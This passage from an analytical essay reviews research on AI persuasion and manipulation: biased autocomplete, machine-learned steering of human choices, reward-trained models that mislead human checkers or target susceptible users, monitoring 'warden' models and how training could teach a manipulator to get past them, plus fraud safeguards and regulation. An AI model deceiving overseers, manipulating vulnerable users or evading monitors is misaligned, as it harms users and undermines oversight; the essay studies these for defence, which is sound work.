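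*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which shifted their opinions less than the assistant shifted its users' opinions. In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. The assistant again moved people's opinions towards its position, on topics such as fracking and the death penalty, while the opinions of unassisted writers did not change.

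About 30% of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This is hard to explain by who chose to ignore the assistant. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started out further from its position than the rest.

In the second experiment, some people learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted any less. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

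A warning seems to have worked better in conversation than it did with autocomplete. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT argued for a view that most economists hold but the participant rejected. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the other political party, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. This warning gave people an opponent to resist, which the autocomplete warning may not have done. But ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, so the warning probably also made people less receptive to having their mistakes corrected.

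Perhaps people can't resist an AI's writing suggestions the way they resist human manipulation, because the suggestions influence them before they have a position to defend. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combines 19 interviews with records of 1,291 writing sessions, found that people often began judging suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then built on what the AI had suggested. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

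Autocomplete is a new channel for a kind of self-persuasion much older than language models. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations: people may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, work out what they think by looking at what they wrote, or find the suggested arguments easier to remember. Jakesch and colleagues add that the slant appeared in people's first sentence, which we wouldn't expect if good arguments were slowly convincing them.

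One possible defence is to write down your own thoughts before asking AI for help, as Naaman does, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Like a rule against sending money to online acquaintances, this habit doesn't require people to notice that they are being influenced. It is unclear how much people need it, because the experiments used deliberately one-sided assistants and measured opinions soon after the writing. Ordinary assistants are probably less one-sided, but people use them every day.

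### Steering people through a game

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a machine to search for weaknesses in how people choose. In their simplest game, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees a smiling face (a reward) or a sad one. Before each choice, the machine sets which squares would give a reward, in order to make the player prefer one particular square, the target. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

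The researchers trained a neural network on records of 484 players to predict people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system to steer this simulated player toward one of two squares, and tested it on 157 real people. The real players chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

The machine relied on timing. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that square. The table shows how this could work in a game of 100 choices, with invented numbers for the rewards the player receives.

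| | Target | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the machine places | 25 | 25 |
| Times the player picks the square | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards the player receives | 21 | 3 |
| How often the square seems to pay | 30% | 10% |

Preferring the target makes sense given the rewards the player received, and thinking carefully about those rewards would not reveal the 22 they missed on the other square.

Nobody told the machine to use this strategy, so it is an example of training discovering a way to influence people. But the researchers could describe the strategy afterwards, and a human cheat would recognize it. Romance scammers use a cruder version when they let a victim withdraw some early profits. The machine timed every reward to the player's likely next move, which is closer to a new arrangement of known mechanisms than to a new mechanism.

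The experiment's more worrying result is that what worked on a simulated player mostly worked on real people too. The machine got the simulated player to choose the target 76% of the time and real people 70% of the time, so it kept about three-quarters of its effect above chance (20 of 26 points). Language models are often poor stand-ins for people, but this simulated player had learned from human choices in the same game. A company with years of records of when its users stay and leave could build a similar stand-in, though a conversation has far more possible moves than a choice between two squares.

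Dezfouli and colleagues also succeeded in a game that required players to hold back a response and in one where two partners exchanged money. CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, said the same method could be used to build trust instead of exploiting it.

Later work has tried to explain how such steering works. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) replaces the large network that predicts people's choices with a tiny one that researchers can inspect, and proposes using it to check whether a system's rewards are covertly steering its users. In the game with two squares, a companion version of the paper traces the steering to one part of the choice process, the response to getting no reward. If this method works outside games, researchers who go looking might soon be able to describe even a strategy nobody had thought of.

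### Pictures altered to fool machines

The best candidate for a new mechanism comes from vision. Someone who can compute the right tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make an image-recognition program confidently label an elephant as a clock. People looking at the same picture still see an elephant and at most notice a little noise.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether subtle image changes that mislead machines also affect people. In an early experiment, people who briefly saw altered pictures made more mistakes, but the changes were fairly large and might just have hidden important details. The researchers therefore ran three more experiments, each with about 390 people. Participants looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose which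 looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version to look like a cat to machines and gave the other the mirror image of that alteration, so both were altered by the same amount.

In a study by Veerabadran and colleagues, people picked the same version of an image as the machines about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. They did so even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, though larger changes had more effect. The researchers think people and machines are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

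The mechanism is new in the sense that no human forger could have made these pictures by hand, and a participant could hardly have explained the choice. But its effect on people is very weak. An alteration that completely changes a machine's answer shifts a person's only slightly. The participants still knew what the picture showed, and the alteration mattered only because the question gave them almost nothing else to go on.

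These experiments also didn't try to change anyone's beliefs or get them to do anything. The equivalent in conversation would be wording that influences people for reasons nobody can explain, even after studying it. Evidence that people respond to faint patterns in pictures makes such wording slightly more plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

### What training on human approval has taught models

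Language models have also learned some manipulation directly from rewards. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing people its answers were right without making the answers correspondingly better. People checking its work became more likely to approve mistakes. Williams and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users could learn to manipulate the more susceptible ones while behaving well with the rest.

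The individual tactics were familiar. Wen and colleagues' models selected or invented supporting evidence, gave plausible but faulty arguments, and wrote programs that were hard to check. People who want to get bad work past an inspector do the same. Con artists also choose susceptible victims, and a good reputation with everyone else helps them. Later studies in which researchers rewarded models for persuading people also found mostly familiar tactics. El and Zou's models sometimes made more false claims, and the replies selected in Hackenburg and colleagues' study contained more facts.

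Selective targeting is still a problem for anyone testing a model. If the model manipulates only 1 user in 50, a test on 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of its targets. The model might use only tactics that an expert would recognize, but the expert can't do so without seeing a manipulative conversation.

These models had limited training and the researchers could report only what they recognized, so this evidence doesn't show that reward training produces only tactics humans already use.

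### An old argument against a weaker defence

AI can be unusually persuasive with ordinary tactics if people are less guarded against it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial view.

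People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. Tomaino argues that they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Many thought an AI had no real opinions, or had a fixed position programmed into it.

The same model wrote the replies in both groups, so no special tactic can explain the difference. McGuire's inoculation was meant to strengthen defences such as arguing back, but practice at arguing back won't help someone who doesn't bother to do it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had the same influence whether people believed a human or an AI had written them. The two results are consistent if the lost defence is arguing back, because people who are told they are right have nothing to argue against.

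The exercise question is trivial, and people may argue harder over politics or money. They may also treat some humans the same way, such as a call-centre worker reading from a script. If Tomaino is right about the cause, people should argue more with a chatbot they believe can change its mind, which would be easy to test.

In debates run by Hackenburg and colleagues, nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections. But opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

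### Why a checklist can't find a new tactic

Researchers usually measure manipulation by checking for tactics on a list. Yue and colleagues, for example, had a model score each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. A chatbot that relied entirely on a strategy not on the list would score 0 out of 150 and appear to be the safest one they tested.

The results may be only weak evidence that the list covers everything important. The higher a model's total score, the less the simulated users resisted it, and the correlation was very strong (−0.89). But GPT-4o played those users and another version of GPT-4o did the scoring, so the correlation may mostly reflect that a model gives way to what a similar model scores as manipulative.

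With real people, scores for manipulation and persuasion are almost unrelated to how far beliefs move. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, on subjects such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on AI. The researchers then applied nine scores from existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04), and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

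Language models that directly predicted each person's final belief did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. Part of this success may have come from the starting beliefs, which the models were also given, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points. The models may also have picked up signs of influence in the conversations that the checklists missed.

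### Looking at what is left over

A better approach than a checklist starts from the effect. Researchers measure how far people moved, work out how much of this the known ingredients can explain, and see whether anything remains. Hackenburg and colleagues' debates allow a version of this residual test, because humans and AI had the same task. In simplified form, they fitted

opinion afterwards = a + b × log(number of claims) + c × (1 if the persuader is human, 0 if AI),

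with adjustments for the person's earlier opinion and the issue. The number c is what remains. If AI had some hidden method that worked regardless of how many claims it made, it should beat humans who made equally many, and c would be clearly negative.

The estimate of c was −0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 1.1. The AI's total lead ranged from about 4 to 8 points across the groups of humans, so the number of claims could account for most or all of it. That estimate excludes the AI that the researchers had slowed to human speed. With it included, c was +1.4 (−0.1 to 3.0), so humans if anything got slightly more out of each claim, and no unknown tactic is needed to explain these results.

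These results don't rule out a hidden advantage either. The first interval allows for one of up to 3 points, which would be about half of a typical lead. The unrestricted AI also made roughly 37 claims per conversation, while the debaters made only a handful, so few conversations can have had similar numbers of claims. The comparison therefore depends on having the right curve to connect the two groups.

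A hidden tactic could also be used more often as the number of claims rises. An AI might be unusually good at sensing which claim a person is ready to hear next. It would use this skill more in conversations with more claims, so the equation would include the benefit in b, as if it came from the claims themselves. To separate the effect of the skill from the effect of the claims, researchers would have to set the number of claims at random and vary who chose them.

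The larger problem is that the debates gave new tactics little chance to appear. They were text conversations between strangers that lasted about 14 minutes, which is too short for a tactic that depends on knowing when someone feels lonely or on slowly changing what they expect from a friend. The models were general-purpose and instructed to provide information. They had not been repeatedly trained on what changed people's minds, which is the process that might lead to a new tactic.

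In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, the AI's arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci's assistant moved people more than a list of those arguments did, though some people may have skimmed the list, which would explain part of the gap. A plausible and fairly ordinary explanation for the rest is that the assistant got people to write the arguments as their own, or at least consider doing so. A residual test can reveal that an effect has a cause not yet accounted for, but identifying that cause takes further work.

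A companion app would be a more promising place to look for a new tactic than a policy debate. Its developer could list the known tactics in advance and check, after each round of training, whether users were spending more time in the app than those tactics and better conversation could explain. If the unexplained time kept growing, that would be a reason to suspect a new tactic. Only the developer currently has the records to run this test, and a developer who earns money from the extra time has little reason to publish the result.

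## What institutions and protective software can do when individuals cannot tell

Labels, software and institutions can protect people from manipulation they don't notice, but some of these protections still depend on recognizing the tactic. A warning label helps only if the reader then resists, and software that screens for guilt trips needs a way to identify them. A bank, however, can hold a suspicious transfer without knowing what anyone said to the customer.

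### Labels

The simplest proposal is to tell people that a machine wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which was credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

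Earlier studies of AI labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use it. Labels seem to affect people's opinion of a text more than the text's influence on them, as warnings did with flattery.

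Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice disclosing this on 1,500 British adults (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). All of them talked to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide its goal. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. People learned almost nothing new from the notice, since at least 98% of every group, including the group without it, said they had talked to an AI.

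A third group also saw a card stating that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, which position it would argue for and how it would try to persuade them. The card quoted part of the chatbot's instructions. The effect fell to 6.3 points in this group. Participants argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

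This worked much better than the sycophancy warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, perhaps because those warnings described a chatbot's habit of agreeing with people, while the card described an opponent with an aim. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings also fail because people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

Disclosing the aim could help people resist even a new tactic, because they don't have to recognize it. But disclosure depends on honesty. A fraudster won't fill in the card, and a company that rewards its chatbot for time spent in the app may not think of the chatbot as having an aim. The card also left half of the chatbot's influence in place. Because the chatbot argued mostly from facts, the card may have led people to reject some good evidence along with the bad.

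### Software that watches the conversation

Software could warn people about a manipulator that discloses nothing. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) added a second language model, the warden, to conversations between a person and a chatbot. After each chatbot message, the warden reads the conversation so far and either sends nothing or sends the person a note of two or three sentences, with a risk level and one suggested action. It can't block the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot never sees its notes.

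In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions while talking to a chatbot: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which plan to pitch to a board, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the chatbot secretly pushed for a bad choice. People made that choice 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some would have chosen badly anyway, so the chatbot didn't cause all of the 65.4%. The warden reduced the rate of bad choices by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The reduction for hiring was only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

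The warden also interfered with honest chatbots. People who talked to one made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden monitored the conversation. In the hiring task, for example, the warden often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, which makes that drawback look small next to the 35-point benefit. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 conversations in which manipulation is less common.

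| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,750 | 430 |
| 20% | 700 | 688 |
| 1% | 35 | 851 |

If 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative, the warden is worth having only if preventing one bad decision makes up for losing about 24 good ones. That may be true when the bad decision is to give a stranger every file on a computer, but it is less likely for everyday advice. The estimate of 8.6 points is rough because it comes from about 240 honest conversations. Losing some of the good decisions also did little harm, since people who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload or paste the file it needed.

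Cost is a smaller obstacle than privacy. Wachowiak and colleagues spent roughly $700 on 16,212 simulated conversations, or about four cents per conversation for all the models involved. A warden has to read everything, which raises a privacy problem, so they suggest running it as a local model to avoid sending the conversations to another company.

Smith and colleagues built a more detailed warning system called DISARM. Before writing each reply, the chatbot in their experiment decides whether to use a manipulative tactic and which hidden incentive to serve. After the third reply, DISARM interrupts with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. A user who clicks on the reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, and an explanation of how it works and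 the chatbot's possible goal. A summary keeps count across the conversation.

In the experiment, 488 Americans asked this chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, while it steered them towards a harmful belief. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards that belief, and those with DISARM moved 3.3. The DISARM users resisted without much confrontation. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance.

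But DISARM took the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which no real manipulator would share, so it didn't have to detect them. When Smith and colleagues had a language model label the tactics from the text alone, its labels agreed with human labels barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.01 to 0.11). The two human labellers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). The 12-point reduction therefore shows what DISARM could achieve with nearly perfect detection. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result also can't show how often DISARM would put people off good advice.

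It is also unclear how much naming the tactics helped, because DISARM also told people that the chatbot might be manipulating them and what its aim might be. The card that halved the influence of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot disclosed both the chatbot's aim and its method, so that experiment can't separate their effects either. A new experiment could do so by showing some people only the tactics and others only the aim. If the aim mattered most, protective software would benefit more from a good guess at a chatbot's aim than from a long list of tactics.

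### When the persuader is more capable than the watcher

A warden's task is in some ways easier than a manipulator's, because the warden isn't the target of the manipulation and only has to raise a doubt. Wachowiak and colleagues tested wardens of different strengths in simulated conversations, with a language model playing the person making the decision. The manipulative chatbot succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated person, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. In the experiment with real people, the warden was also a weaker model than the chatbot it watched.

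This is encouraging, but the differences in ability were small compared with the gap people worry about between today's models and a far better persuader. The simulated people also followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did.

A bigger limitation is that nobody had trained the manipulator to get past the warden. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for succeeding while a warden monitored it, training would favour messages that the warden classified as routine. The developer could train the chatbot against a copy of any publicly available warden. A weak warden would probably be easier to get past, so its good results against an untrained manipulator may not hold against a trained one.

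Protective software may also miss tactics that it doesn't know or can't identify. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several older models could find 23 listed tactics in invented examples. The models easily found appeals to authority and fear, but several scored below 0.20 on red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation, on a scale where 1 means finding every case without a false alarm. A model would presumably do even worse with a tactic that wasn't on the list.

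The warden's instructions name some familiar tactics, such as false urgency, impersonating an authority and guilt, but they also cover suspicious claims, pressure that grows when the person resists, and attempts to bypass established procedures. Some of the warden's most useful notes were about the request itself. One warned a person that a website project didn't need access to all their personal files, and another advised someone to stick to their own calculation of which fund would pay best.

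Such advice can work whatever tactic the chatbot uses, provided the decision has an answer the warden can check. Hiring decisions often don't, which may be why the warden helped least with them. It would have even less to check if a chatbot were slowly changing someone's politics or their view of a friend.

### Checks that ignore the conversation

Some safeguards don't look at the conversation at all. They apply to the payment or other action that the manipulator wants.

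| Check | How it works | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment delay | The bank holds a transfer for hours or days | A victim who still believes the story when the delay ends |
| Payee confirmation | The bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account | A scammer who gives the account's real name and a good excuse for it |
| Call-back | An employee phones the person who supposedly made the request, on a number already on file | A genuine request from someone whom the scammer has deceived |
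| Two-person approval | A second person has to approve the action | A story that convinces both people |

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay works best against a lie that has to succeed quickly, such as a fake call from the police. It is weaker against an AI that has spent two months becoming the victim's closest friend, because the victim may use the extra time to ask it for reassurance.

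Two-person approval depends on the two people judging separately. If a scam would fool 20% of employees and the second employee judges independently, it fools both only 4% of the time. If the second employee approves whatever the first one sends, the scam still succeeds 20% of the time. Automation makes it easier to manipulate both of them at once. Two employees who ask the same AI assistant for advice also aren't fully independent.

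### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, payment companies in Britain have had to refund most people whom a scammer tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally, which gives both a reason to stop scams that their customers don't recognize.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, examined the rule's first year. (APP means authorised push payment, a transfer the customer approved.) The value of these scams on Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Payment companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The share of stolen money that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

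If the rule caused this fall, it probably did so by changing companies' behaviour. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected fraud levels. The PSR reports no sign that refunds made customers reckless, which some people had predicted. In the rule's first 18 months, companies rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been too careless (PSR, 2026).

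It is harder to show that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every company at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the companies that previously had the most. The rule may have given those companies the strongest incentive to act, but companies also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without any new rule. Somewhat better evidence is that the companies told Frontier Economics the rule was an important reason they strengthened their controls.

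UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, instead found that this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It dates each scam by when a company closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics uses the date of the victim's payment. Frontier Economics' method is better for comparing scams before and after the rule, but it misses recent scams that victims haven't noticed or reported yet. According to UK Finance, victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize they are being scammed. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about long-running scams, where a patient AI could help fraudsters most.

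The rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. This could exclude much of the money lost to romance baiting, since its fake investments involve cryptocurrency. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says card payments and international transfers are excluded too. Frontier Economics thinks some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, in which case the 21% fall would overstate the true reduction.

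To get a refund, a victim still has to notice the scam and report it within 13 months. In a survey for the PSR, 49% of victims had not tried to get their money back.

Regulators would find it hard to copy this rule for companion apps. A bank can see how much money left an account, but an unwanted hour of conversation or a changed opinion is hard to value in money, and most users would never file a claim.

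### What the law bans and what companies test for

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The article doesn't list tactics, so it could cover one that nobody has seen before. But the ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

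That condition keeps ordinary advertising legal, but it also makes gradual manipulation hard to ban. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could count months of small effects on one user but would still have to show that they added up to significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues warn that harms too small to matter for any individual may be large for society. They also note that ethical experiments can't cause significant harm, so the most direct evidence will usually come after people have been harmed.

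The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. The code covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, including through long conversations whose influence people can't reasonably detect. This includes much of what critics fear from a superhuman persuader. But developers set their own limits for how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

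Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, partly based on experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Those experiments measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, but the threshold doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. Someone still has to judge whether a change in a low-stakes experiment implies severe harm outside it.

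OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its safety framework. The first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new version tracked only severe risks that OpenAI could measure and that were new and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

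The investigations have exposed real scam networks, and the approach is reasonable if persuasion mostly does slow, reversible harm. But slow harm is the kind that users and outside institutions are least likely to notice. Investigating customers can't reveal problems with the company's own training, such as the update that same month that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### How quickly each defence can change

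Laws change much more slowly than models. Gallegos and colleagues tested AI labels with text from GPT-4o in July 2024, a month before the EU AI Act came into force. By the time the Act's disclosure duty for chatbots applied two years later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were testing disclosure with GPT-5.6. Britain's refund rule became a legal duty 16 months after the policy was published in June 2023. The rule's evaluation appeared in July 2026, and the PSR scheduled a formal consultation on changes for December. A new model can arrive within months. Wachowiak and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in simulations that ended in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 was available by July.

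Companies and software developers can respond faster. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of users' complaints, and a developer could rewrite a warden's instructions in an afternoon. Both depend on somebody first noticing the problem, which may take far longer than fixing it.

A rule that is slow to change can still work if it doesn't depend on particular tactics or models. Britain's refund rule doesn't list the lies banks should look for, so the regulator doesn't have to amend it when scammers change their story. The banks have a reason to adapt their checks because they pay for the scams they miss.
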